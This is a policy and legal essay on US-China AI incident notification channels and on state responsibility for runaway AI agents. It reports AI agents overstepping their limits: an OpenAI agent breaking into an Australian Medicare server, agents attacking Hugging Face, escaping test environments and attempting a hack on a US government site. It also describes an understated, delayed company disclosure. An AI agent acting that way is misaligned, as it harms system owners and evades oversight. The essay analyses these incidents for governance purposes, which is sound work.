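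If detection, reporting, grading and contact each took six hours, the other government would hear about it a day after the agent went out of control. Officials could save time by sending a short preliminary notice while they are still grading the incident, provided both governments accept that the incident may turn out to be nothing.

### What a first notice could contain

Suppose an agent run by an American company has entered the network of a Chinese provincial statistics office. A useful first notice could cover five points:

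- which systems the agent reached, and when
- whether it is still active and whether its operator can stop it
- which internet addresses and accounts it used, so that defenders can find it and shut it out
- how the activity might look from the Chinese side
- what the sender doesn't know yet, and whom to contact at any hour

This would fit the limits Elmgren and Koh set for their proposed channel, which would carry technical facts about an incident but no intelligence and no argument about who was behind it. They suggest that the two countries write a standard template, drawing on existing frameworks, including the OECD's. The notice need not explain how the company built its model, and a first version could leave out the company's name.

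The flaw that let the agent in is harder to handle. If it is in widely used software, a full description could help Chinese hackers enter American networks that still have the same flaw. The notice could instead advise the statistics office to disconnect a particular service and leave the explanation until the software's maker has fixed the flaw. Even then, however the notice was worded, Chinese officials would learn that an American company has an agent capable of the intrusion.

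### The proposed designs

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published two designs, and Elmgren is an author of both. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum, which they call AIRID, with four functions:

1. developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
2. routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and domestic rules
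3. establishing procedures for notifying each other of incidents
4. consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened

A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, each with its own lead agencies and organisations. Representatives appointed by the two governments would lead the coordinating group. Technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists would take part, on both military and non-military matters. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as a drone that strays across a border.

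Their main precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if it meets regularly, stays narrow and gives both sides a reason to attend. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. Officials can still write definitions in a forum that sometimes stops meeting, but they can't rely on it to report an attack in progress.

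The other IAPS design is for the emergency line itself. Elmgren and Koh published it as provisional recommendations after the May 2026 summit. They want a bilateral channel between the United States and China because the two countries lead in advanced AI and a small group is easier to coordinate. The channel would be voluntary and impose no enforceable commitments. Civilian agencies would run it, since military contacts are especially likely to break down in a political quarrel. Their staff would exchange messages regularly so that the line works when they need it.

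They suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, with CAISI providing technical knowledge. The State Department already runs the US end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, so it has experience staffing such a line. China's Foreign Ministry could be its counterpart, supported by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main AI regulator. Alternatively, the CAC could lead, which would give the Americans a more direct route to technical experts. The proposal leaves out the US Treasury, whose secretary has done most of the negotiating. If the Treasury kept the channel, it would need to borrow nearly all the expertise.

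Their channel would cover malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. It would exclude clearly adversarial attacks that a government has attributed to a state. This should keep the channel from filling up with accusations of espionage, while still allowing governments to report an attack by an unknown group. But investigators may change their minds about who is responsible partway through an incident. If American officials suddenly stopped answering questions about an intrusion, their Chinese counterparts could guess that Washington had decided to blame a state.

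In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings in July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) proposed a more modest arrangement. Experts from government agencies in both countries would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce particular dangers, such as hacking, weapons misuse and faulty AI advice that damages infrastructure. Neither side would have to give anything up in return for the other's cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander thought the next phase of talks could not deliver Triolo's proposed crisis mechanism with agreed "red lines". They were about half right, since in September the two governments announced an incident channel but no red lines.

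In the Brookings proposal, MacCarthy and Schonander say the failed Geneva talks of 2024 drifted into politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. This explanation may be too simple, because the Chinese delegation also included the CAC and the ministries for science and for industry and information technology, according to Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* The trouble may have been who led the delegation and what instructions it had. Still, pairing senior officials with specialists, as MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, would help with the gap Xiao describes between expertise and authority.

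| | AIRID (Godek and Elmgren) | Emergency channel (Elmgren and Koh) | Technical exchange (MacCarthy and Schonander) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Definitions, routine sharing, notification procedures and reviews | Quick notice of urgent incidents | Comparing ways to test models and reduce risks |
| Who takes part | Officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists, including military ones | Civilian agencies | Government experts backed by senior officials |
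| Urgent notice | Under procedures the two sides would establish | Yes, but voluntary | Perhaps a commitment to make contact |
| What it leaves to others | Military AI in the physical world | State-attributed attacks, intelligence and wider AI disputes | Export controls, access to US models and binding limits |

The designs are easy to combine. Elmgren and Koh say their channel might be part of a standing dialogue or run alongside it, and the technical exchange could be one of the dialogue's routine activities.

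### The Medicare intrusion

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time (still 18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed.

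OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability", at an address the public can use to report security flaws. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later in their daily check of the inbox. They began validating the claim the following Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived.

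| Stage | Dates in 2026 (Australian time) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Before OpenAI's recorded discovery | 19 June to 12 August | About 54 days |
| Before OpenAI told Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | About 29 days |
| Before anyone read the email | 10 to 11 September | Almost 36 hours |
| Before the Prime Minister's office knew | 11 to 19 September | About 8 days |

The email was fairly informative. It explained what the model had been able to read, mentioned a small test file the model had created on the server, said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records or of a lasting foothold, and offered a briefing. But it said the model had "identified a way" to make the server carry out instructions, which sounds like a researcher reporting a bug. Someone sorting that inbox could easily have missed that a foreign company's agent had broken into a government system.

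At the hearing on 6 October, Kwon apologised and accepted that OpenAI should have contacted ministers. He said staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and wanted to tell their technical counterparts, KBC reports. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying it is "better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI had other ways to reach the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles about a week before the formal notice, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the intrusion by then.

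Every step failed to some degree. Detection took the longest, but the following four weeks are harder to excuse because someone at OpenAI had already written the incident down. The Australian delay was shorter but would have mattered most in a live attack, because OpenAI's agents could have repeated their takeover at Hugging Face more than twice while the email sat unread.

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review on 10 November and called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". One recommendation is to consider compulsory reporting of AI incidents within a set time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't see how the reviewers divided the blame between OpenAI and Services Australia. It plans to introduce a law in 2027.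 Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, and acknowledged that for now they decide whether to report.

### Would the designs have helped Australia?

All three designs are for the United States and China. If the United States and Australia had had equivalents, the emergency channel would have put a trained person at the Australian end, which could have saved most of the last nine days. It could not have helped before OpenAI told the US government, and a voluntary channel between governments gives a company no new reason to tell its own.

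The intrusion might not have qualified for the emergency line anyway. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as one that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. An agent reading a statistics server meets neither condition, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the privacy effects minor. Under AIRID, officials could have raised the case in their routine exchanges or reviewed it afterwards, so the forum suits this sort of event better than the emergency line. The technical exchange might have shortened the longest delay by spreading better ways to monitor agents, but only if the companies adopted them.

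A domestic reporting duty would have saved more time than any of these. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, the US government would have known roughly 26 days before Services Australia received the email. This supports Triolo's view that both countries need domestic reporting systems. Elmgren and Koh agree that such systems are underdeveloped but don't want to wait for them, because a channel also takes time to build. That seems right, as long as nobody relies on the channel to find out what companies know.

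### Agents on American government websites

The US government had a similar experience as a recipient. On 25 September, the day Xi's visit to Washington ended, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used several federal websites in unexpected ways. They had retrieved public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sites and from the Census Bureau. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on the Education Department's civil rights office site, which failed.

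OpenAI said none of this amounted to a breach. But according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*, one agent had reached the Census data with login credentials it found online. That would arguably meet Triolo's trigger of unauthorised access, even though the data were public. The activity happened in the summer, and OpenAI had told the agencies only in the preceding weeks. Altman admitted that the company had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, and said it was prioritising the most severe.

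The attempted hack came to light through Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI and is independent of OpenAI. It found traces of agents' activity on the open web, including activity aimed at the Justice Department and at state websites from California to New York. Some of this activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI".

Outsiders can sometimes detect a company's agents before the company reports them, which makes AI incidents a little more like radiation than the Hugging Face case suggested. If Chinese researchers found similar traces on a ministry's website, Beijing might want to ask Washington about them before any American official had heard of the incident. A channel between the governments should therefore carry questions as well as notices, and "we don't know yet" should be an acceptable reply for the first few hours.

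### Reasons to stay silent

A company or government that reports an incident reveals a weakness. OpenAI would have to admit that its controls had failed, and a government might have to admit that a foreign agent had spent weeks in its network. Notices about unreleased models are especially sensitive because a rival can learn from them what the next generation can do. The White House has accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, the Los Angeles Times reports, so White House officials would probably scrutinize any notice describing how a new model worked.

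A notice limited to addresses, times and account names would reveal much less about a model than one that included its instructions or reasoning. Triolo told VOA that an incident channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but that whether it lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Each government could agree not to pass notices to its own AI companies or publish them without permission. Neither could check that the other kept this promise, so a careful sender would assume that anything in a notice may reach a competitor.

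Liability gives companies another reason to delay reporting. The Australian review recommends considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model causing harm. On its own, this could discourage early reports, because a company might be supplying evidence for its own prosecution. The review also recommends exploring protection for those who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to Australia's existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how officials can use information companies give them about cyber incidents.

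The two measures work well together if the protection covers prompt reports and the penalties fall on companies that hide an incident or ignore an obvious danger. But Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government's plan for the law doesn't mention such protection. Until it does, a company's lawyers would have good reason to check every notice carefully before the company sends it.

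Embarrassment affects governments as much as companies. Information Age reports that the tabled messages show Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the intrusion before they were ready to. That worry would be stronger in a dispute between Washington and Beijing, because the recipient of a notice could publish it to humiliate the sender. Prompt notices would be less embarrassing if both governments sent them regularly, because a country that reports a few small incidents every quarter looks conscientious, whereas its first notice in two years would attract attention.

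The Medicare delay doesn't prove that any of these motives caused it. OpenAI was sorting through billions of runs, and Kwon's account that staff treated the intrusion as a technical matter is plausible. Some delays come from simple confusion, and a clear place to send reports and a deadline would do more to prevent those than legal protection would.

### Reasons to doubt a notice

An official who receives a notice has to consider that it may be a lie. A government whose hackers have been caught could blame a runaway agent, since the technical traces may look the same. The opposite error, mistaking an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack, is also likely. Xiao warns that officials could make this mistake when trust is low and retaliate before they have the facts. She also describes how China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after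 which the Chinese company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude. A backdoor is a hidden way in that someone usually puts there on purpose, so calling a flaw a backdoor can imply an accusation.

A notice would be more believable if it arrived before the victim had noticed anything, because a spy has little reason to confess that early. It would also be more believable if it helped the victim remove the intruder. If the notice lists the addresses and stolen passwords the agent used, the victim can block them all, and a government that wanted to keep spying would lose its access. Neither feature is conclusive, because a government could give up one operation to protect a better one, or send the notice just after learning that the victim had found the intruder.

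The recipient may also suspect that the sender is using the alert to gather intelligence. If American officials ask whether an agent appears in a Chinese power company's records, an honest answer would reveal how closely China monitors its grid. The simplest remedy is to require the recipient only to acknowledge the alert. China could then search its own records and decide later how much to share. It should also be free to ignore any software the sender offers as a fix, because few governments would run a rival's program on a power grid.

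Routine contact would make both kinds of suspicion easier to manage. If officials have exchanged thirty small notices and most proved accurate, they have some basis for judging the next one. Xiao has also suggested joint or parallel exercises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. An exercise could include a false alarm and a disguised attack, so that each side learns what the other would do when it can't tell them apart. The reviews AIRID would hold after an incident could serve the same purpose if participants admit their mistakes.

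It is less clear whether notification should be voluntary, as Elmgren and Koh propose. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on and gives neither country an enforceable claim against the other. But every reason to stay silent is strongest in the worst incidents, which are the ones the channel exists for. A reasonable compromise would make most notices voluntary but require both countries to acknowledge every message and to report a short list of grave events, such as an agent that its developer can't stop and that has entered the other country's networks.

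### Objections in Washington and Beijing

After the September summit, McGuire questioned how much any talks could achieve, because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to accept limits. This is a strong argument against expecting the two to restrain their AI development, but a weaker one against a warning line, which would require little of either country and would not weaken its position in AI. VOA reports that McGuire himself thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

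People with experience of official talks are cautious too. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety* describes a poll of experts who had taken part in US-China dialogues under Obama, Trump and Biden. They gave only two of twelve possible AI safety topics a better than even chance of productive discussion. One of those was nuclear risk, on which the two countries already had an understanding.

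Some Americans fear that Beijing would demand concessions from Washington in return for taking part. Remler told the Los Angeles Times that the US needs clear-eyed expectations, and the newspaper described a pattern in which China claims to be behind and then wins concessions. Elmgren and Koh take this seriously, and think the best protection is for both governments to see roughly the same danger, so that neither can use the channel as leverage. Mythos and the incidents of 2026 have probably brought the two governments' views closer. Washington could also refuse to trade anything for the channel, since if Beijing joined only to get better chips, it would probably stop using the channel at the next dispute over them.

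Sullivan's warning that Beijing treats American proposals for limits as a trap applies more to some parts of the plan than to others. A duty to report runaway agents would at first fall mostly on American companies, so it is hard to see how it would trap China. But Washington could use rules about testing models before release to argue that Chinese models are unsafe and that other countries shouldn't buy them. Pressure on open-weight models would look even more like a trap. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep it out of the talks, partly because the US government itself encourages companies to release such models.

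Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incident reporting and crisis communication, but says China would not accept a passive role in frameworks that the United States alone had defined. She also warns against using AI security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. Her condition on definitions is fair, and it is practical because a Chinese duty officer will apply a definition more willingly if Chinese officials helped to write it. AIRID's first function would give Chinese officials that chance.

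Xiao mainly objects that the US wants to discuss shared dangers while expanding sanctions and export controls, a contradiction she thinks could undermine the talks. She asks both sides to avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue, but in November the new US chip rule took effect on the day the presidents met. Her argument is a problem for the American writers who would simply keep export controls separate from the talks, because Beijing showed in Geneva that it may not respect that separation.

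Still, Washington could not fully meet her request. If it postponed every restriction until after the next meeting, China could delay them indefinitely by scheduling more meetings. Xiao also criticizes Beijing, which she says has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks. She suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies of each country and building a more formal system later. The two governments could exchange those names without settling their dispute over chips.

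## When is a state answerable for an AI incident, and when may another state respond?

A government can warn another about an AI incident without having broken any rule, just as a country can report a disease outbreak it did nothing to cause. Unlike a duty to notify, legal responsibility for the incident affects whether it can lawfully lead to conflict escalation. If the incident counts as a state's own act and breaches one of that state's obligations, the injured state can demand compensation and may retaliate within limits. Otherwise, the same retaliation could be illegal.

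The main rules are the articles in *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as binding custom, according to *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025). That report has two Chinese and two European authors, so it is a fair guide to what lawyers on both sides accept. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation it owes.

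Chen and colleagues distinguish legal attribution from technical attribution, which establishes where an attack came from and how it worked, and political attribution, which is a public accusation, often based on intelligence. A political accusation cannot by itself justify retaliation that would otherwise be illegal. France's accusation that an Iranian Revolutionary Guard unit hacked French supermarkets was political, though it could support a legal claim because the unit is part of the Iranian state. Even if Bessent is right that the hackers used a Chinese model, that would not make China responsible.

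### One runaway agent, three operators

Four rules matter most for AI agents:

- Article 4: the conduct of a state's organs, such as its ministries and armed forces, is the conduct of the state.
- Article 5: so is the conduct of other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when they act in that role.
- Article 8: so is the conduct of people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
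- Article 11: so is any other conduct that the state "acknowledges and adopts" as its own.

Article 7 adds that a state is responsible for what its organs and empowered bodies do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. No equivalent rule covers people who fall only under Article 8.

Suppose an AI agent built to find flaws in its operator's own software leaves its test environment and shuts down a water company's control system in another country, without anyone having told it to.

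If a private laboratory runs the agent, the damage is usually not the state's act. Most courts and scholars read Article 8 as requiring "effective control" over the specific operation. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set that test in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over American support for rebels. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) recounts that even financing, organising and equipping a group, selecting its targets and planning an operation as a whole did not meet the test. A government that buys a laboratory's products or regulates it badly does much less than that. Some lawyers prefer a looser test of "overall control", but it was developed for organised armed groups and would fit a software company awkwardly.

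Adoption under Article 11 is also hard to show, because approving of an act or benefiting from it isn't enough. But if officials discover the agent in a rival's network and tell the laboratory to leave it there because the data are useful, the laboratory is acting on the state's instructions from then on. Chen and colleagues also report a suggestion that a state may adopt a private operation by using its own cyber capabilities to shield the operation from attempts to stop it.

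The contractor is the hardest case. If the law empowers the contractor to defend government networks on the state's behalf, Article 5 probably applies, and the agent's conduct is attributable to the state even when it exceeds its authority. If the contractor is an ordinary supplier working on a ministry's instructions, only Article 8 can apply, and conduct beyond those instructions is not attributable to the state. A runaway agent has by definition gone beyond what somebody authorised, so the outcome may depend on how the procurement contract describes the work.

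The injured state would struggle to prove effective control here. It would have to show that the ministry controlled the operation from start to finish and kept the power to stop it, but a ministry has no such power over an agent that nobody can stop. The injured state could argue instead that the relevant conduct was the contractor's decision to launch the agent, which the ministry did control. That seems the better argument, because Article 8 concerns persons and an AI agent isn't one, but no court has ruled on it.

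A government testing institute is the simplest case because it is a state organ. Chen and colleagues worry that autonomous systems obscure the human agency that responsibility traditionally requires. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) disagrees for systems fielded by a state organ, because the conduct is then the state's regardless of whether a person or a machine carried out each action. Autonomy makes it harder to blame a particular commander, but that is separate from whether the state is responsible. The second view is more convincing because officials chose to run the system. It is also consistent with the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and international law*, which treats such systems as tools that people use. By this reasoning, Britain would answer for what agents did in its AI Security Institute's test runs, even though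 the models were American.

| Operator | Rule most likely to apply | Effect of the agent exceeding its scope | Is the damage the state's act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private laboratory | Article 8, if the state directed the work | Usually breaks any link to the state | Probably not |
| Contractor with governmental powers | Article 5 | None, if the contractor was acting in its official role | Probably |
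| Ordinary contractor for a ministry | Article 8 | May break the link to the state | Disputed |
| Government testing institute | Article 4 | None | Yes |

This is an awkward result, because a government that tests dangerous models itself takes on more legal risk than one that leaves the testing to companies. The victim of a private laboratory may also struggle to get compensation from the company. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wrote after the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken in. When an agent does it, he added, "the law treats it very differently, at least for now", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*

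A state is answerable for an act attributed to it only if the act also breached international law. Shutting down another state's water company would probably violate that state's sovereignty, but copying a few files might not. Britain has said since 2018 that it doesn't recognise a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, whereas China does. The two could agree that a British agency's AI agent had entered a Chinese network and still disagree about whether Britain had done anything illegal.

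### Whether an accident can be an unlawful use of force

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another. A cyber operation that causes physical damage can count as force, and a growing number of governments would include operations that seriously harm data or computer systems. *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (Buchan, 2026) examines whether a state breaks this rule when its AI system causes such damage by mistake.

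Most of the few scholars who have considered the point think a state breaches the ban on force only if it intends to use force against the country it hits. In their main example, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 because of outdated maps. China protested that the United States had grossly violated its sovereignty, but did not specifically allege a breach of the ban on force. Supporters of the intent requirement conclude that China accepted there was no such breach, because the intended target was Yugoslav.

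Buchan disagrees, concluding from the same record that neither intent nor negligence is necessary. China called the bombing an attack and a transgression of international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and Russia said it violated the UN Charter. Buchan also cites Iran's case over the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 after mistaking it for a fighter jet. Iran argued that a mistaken identification would not have made the shooting any less unlawful.

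The 1999 evidence is too thin to prove either side right, because the diplomats spoke in anger and weren't trying to settle a point of doctrine. Recent government statements on cyber operations support his view more. Australia and New Zealand count effects that a state "intended or reasonably expected", so neither treats intent as essential. But those statements concern which effects count and don't directly address accidents.

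Buchan would limit responsibility by causation rather than intent. A state would be responsible only for damage that would not have happened without its conduct and that a reasonable state could have expected. For example, a state whose surveillance drone crashes in a storm would be responsible if the storm was forecast, but not if the weather was freakish. A state that deploys an AI system without adequate testing should expect almost anything the system does, so it would struggle to argue that the damage was unforeseeable.

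He also considers software that was built only to copy data but finds its own way to delete files or shut down networks. As far as he understood, software could not yet do this. A few months later, OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack, so a government running similar tests can no longer call such behaviour unimaginable. It also could not easily plead *force majeure*, an excuse for events beyond a state's control, because the excuse fails if the state's own conduct helped to cause the event.

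### What a government must know

Even when a laboratory's actions cannot be attributed to the state, the state may be responsible for its own failure to act. This responsibility can arise from due diligence, a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states.

The leading case began in October 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel and 44 sailors died. In 1949 the ICJ held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The Court allowed Britain to rely on indirect evidence of that knowledge, including the close watch Albania kept on the strait, but refused to presume it merely because the mines were in Albanian waters. Albania's failure was largely a failure to notify, so the case is also a precedent for states warning others of dangers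 they did not create.

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts involving information technology. The group described this as a voluntary norm. Governments disagree about whether a binding duty applies as well:

- France, the Netherlands and Japan say that it does.
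- Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said that they do not see enough state practice to establish a binding rule specific to cyberspace. Lawyers usually count the United States among the sceptics.
- China's 2021 paper on sovereignty in cyberspace includes a similar duty not to knowingly allow harmful use of a state's territory.

A binding duty covering runaway agents would at first fall mainly on the United States, as would a duty to report them. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by writers at the Partnership on AI, says only that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow agents to operate from their territory. The 2015 wording also may not cover an accident at a private laboratory, because it concerns "internationally wrongful acts". The rule in the Corfu case was broader, covering acts contrary to the rights of other states.

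If the duty does apply, much depends on what counts as knowledge. Knowing that agents sometimes escape from tests is probably too little, since every government has known that since the summer of 2026. Knowing that a particular agent is inside a foreign network now should be enough, because officials can then order the company to stop it and can warn the victim. It is harder to say whether knowing that one laboratory's controls have failed is enough. A government that knows a company restarted its tests after a failed repair may not know who is in danger, but it has good reason to ask.

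A duty that depends on knowledge can give a state a reason to avoid learning about incidents. If the US government requires companies to report them, it will learn of more agents that it must then do something about. Even without such a requirement, an injured state could argue that the United States knows what California knows, because developers already report certain incidents to California and Article 4 counts a country's territorial units among its organs. American lawyers would contest this, since the article concerns conduct rather than knowledge. The Corfu judgment offers better protection against wilful ignorance, because in that case the Court inferred knowledge that Albania denied having.

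Due diligence requires a state to make reasonable efforts, but not to succeed. A later UN group said in 2021 that a state need not monitor all activity on its territory. It also said that notifying a state of harmful activity on its territory does not imply that the state is responsible, and that acknowledging the notice does not mean agreeing with it. The United States and China both had experts in that group, so their incident channel could adopt these two rules on notification without negotiating the principles again.

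An injured country could still receive no compensation if the responsible government did everything it reasonably could. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks at older schemes for paying victims of nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries, including pooled funds and strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Paying the water company from such a fund would avoid an argument over which government was to blame. The paper acknowledges that rivalry between states makes a global scheme difficult, and the countries whose companies run most of the agents would have to agree to pay into it.

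### From protest to self-defence

An injured state can always protest. It can also take unfriendly steps that break no obligation, known as retorsion, such as expelling diplomats or cancelling a visit. Neither requires it to prove that another state was responsible.

Countermeasures go further because they are acts that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty obligation or disabling a foreign server. The injured state may use them only to make the responsible state stop and repair the damage. They must not involve force and must be proportionate to the injury. The International Law Commission requires the injured state first to demand that the responsible state meet its obligations, then to notify it of the decision to act and offer to negotiate. The injured state can skip the notice and the offer for urgent measures needed to preserve its rights.

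Suppose an AI agent run by a US government agency damages the water company in China, and Washington refuses to stop the test. China could lawfully disable the server that runs the agent, if doing so did no wider damage. If Washington had already stopped the agent and paid for the repairs, disabling the server would be punishment, which the law of countermeasures does not allow. If the agent belonged to a private laboratory, China would first need to show that Washington had breached a duty of its own, probably due diligence. A state that blames the wrong government cannot justify its response as a countermeasure.

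Letting software decide whether to respond to a cyber operation would be risky. *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* finds this use of autonomous tools highly problematic because they seem unable to establish the elements of a wrongful act, including who is responsible for it. An automatic defence that struck back at the source of an intrusion could hit a hospital whose computers the intruder had hijacked.

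A plea of necessity doesn't require anyone to have done wrong, so it suits runaway agents better. It excuses an otherwise illegal act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and the state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the situation. If an American laboratory's agent was about to shut down Shanghai's electricity and nobody in America answered the phone, China might be justified in disabling the agent's server. But if a call to the laboratory would have stopped the agent, disabling the server would not have been the only way, and the plea would fail. A working incident channel would therefore leave fewer situations in which a state could lawfully act alone. Even if the plea succeeded, China might owe compensation for damage to the server's other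 users.

Military self-defence requires an armed attack, which the ICJ has described as one of the gravest forms of force. Lawyers judge whether a cyber operation qualifies by its scale and effects. According to the law firm King Stubb & Kasiva's *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility*, the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential guide by international experts, compares these with the effects of conventional military operations. An agent that crashed passenger aircraft by disabling air traffic control could meet the standard, but the known agent incidents of 2026 fell far short of it.

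Governments differ over how readily to call an incident an armed attack. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, so it does not distinguish between the use of force and an armed attack. NATO said in 2014 that its members could invoke their mutual defence clause over a cyberattack, deciding case by case. In 2021 it added that several smaller attacks might together amount to an armed attack. The 2021 position could cause trouble with AI agents, because many small intrusions by copies of one faulty model would look like a campaign even though nobody had planned one.

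China has been more cautious. Its 2021 position paper on rules for cyberspace urged states to be careful in applying the law of armed conflict and the law on resorting to force, and opposed recognising cyber war as lawful. This caution may discourage a violent response, but it also leaves other governments unsure what China would consider an armed attack on itself.

Using force against a non-state group abroad is even more controversial. The United States, Britain and several other countries say a victim state may strike a group in another country if that country's government is unwilling or unable to stop it. They rely partly on the UN Security Council's recognition of a right to self-defence after the attacks of September 2001. Mexico and Brazil have objected that this position weakens the ban on force, and the ICJ has been reluctant to extend self-defence to attacks in which no state was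 involved. China argued at a UN meeting in 2021 that such strikes need the consent of the state where they take place.

Under the American view, a country that suffered mass deaths from a gang's AI-enabled attack might claim a right to bomb the gang's servers in a third country. That argument is much harder to make about a laboratory's runaway agent, because the laboratory isn't attacking anyone on purpose and its government would normally be willing and able to switch the agent off once told about it.

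### Accidents that look like attacks

All of these responses depend on facts that may be missing in the first days. In the five days before anyone publicly identified Hugging Face's attacker, one of the few clues was an automated framework of a kind common in security research, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026). That clue would have fitted a foreign intelligence service quite well. If the victim had been a defence ministry, officials might have spent those days deciding which country to blame.

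Someone may also disguise a deliberate attack as another country's. Chan suggests that a non-state group could hide the origin of an attack on the United States or China, and that an AI hotline would let the two governments clarify where it came from before the crisis grew. The accused government could support its denial by checking whether its companies control the servers and accounts involved.

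Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), a collection from Tsinghua University's security centre, repeats Xiao's warning that malfunctions can be mistaken for attacks. Dong Ting, writing there about AI disinformation, adds that people assume the worst about anything still unclear when trust is low. A mistaken belief of being under attack led to the shooting down of the Iranian airliner, which killed 290 people. Lawyers still disagree about whether an honest mistake can excuse force used in supposed self-defence.

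In the same collection, Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a channel used only to verify whether an anomaly is "real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading", without trying to solve the crisis or settle blame. His message template includes the time of the incident, the affected sector, signs of possible spoofing, the containment steps taken and preliminary confidence in attribution. Elmgren and Koh, by contrast, would keep arguments about responsibility off their channel. Qi was writing about military AI, but the approach would work for civilian incidents too. A statement such as "low confidence, possibly a private company's agent" could prevent a hasty response, as long as the recipient doesn't treat it as an admission.

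The Chinese and European legal teams in Chen and colleagues' report disagree about how much a victim state must prove. The Chinese team thinks the accusing state should generally bear the burden of proof, even in a dispute that never reaches a court. The European team accepts that accusers should substantiate their claims, but would limit a formal burden of proof to courts and similar bodies. This disagreement matters for countermeasures, but it need not delay a question sent through an incident channel.

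Joint exercises like those Xiao has suggested could also test these legal judgements. In his reply to Chan, Qi recommends scenario discussions among the unofficial experts as an early step. In one scenario, teams could be given the same intrusion but different evidence. The exercise could show which legal response each team thought it could justify and how long it waited before choosing one.

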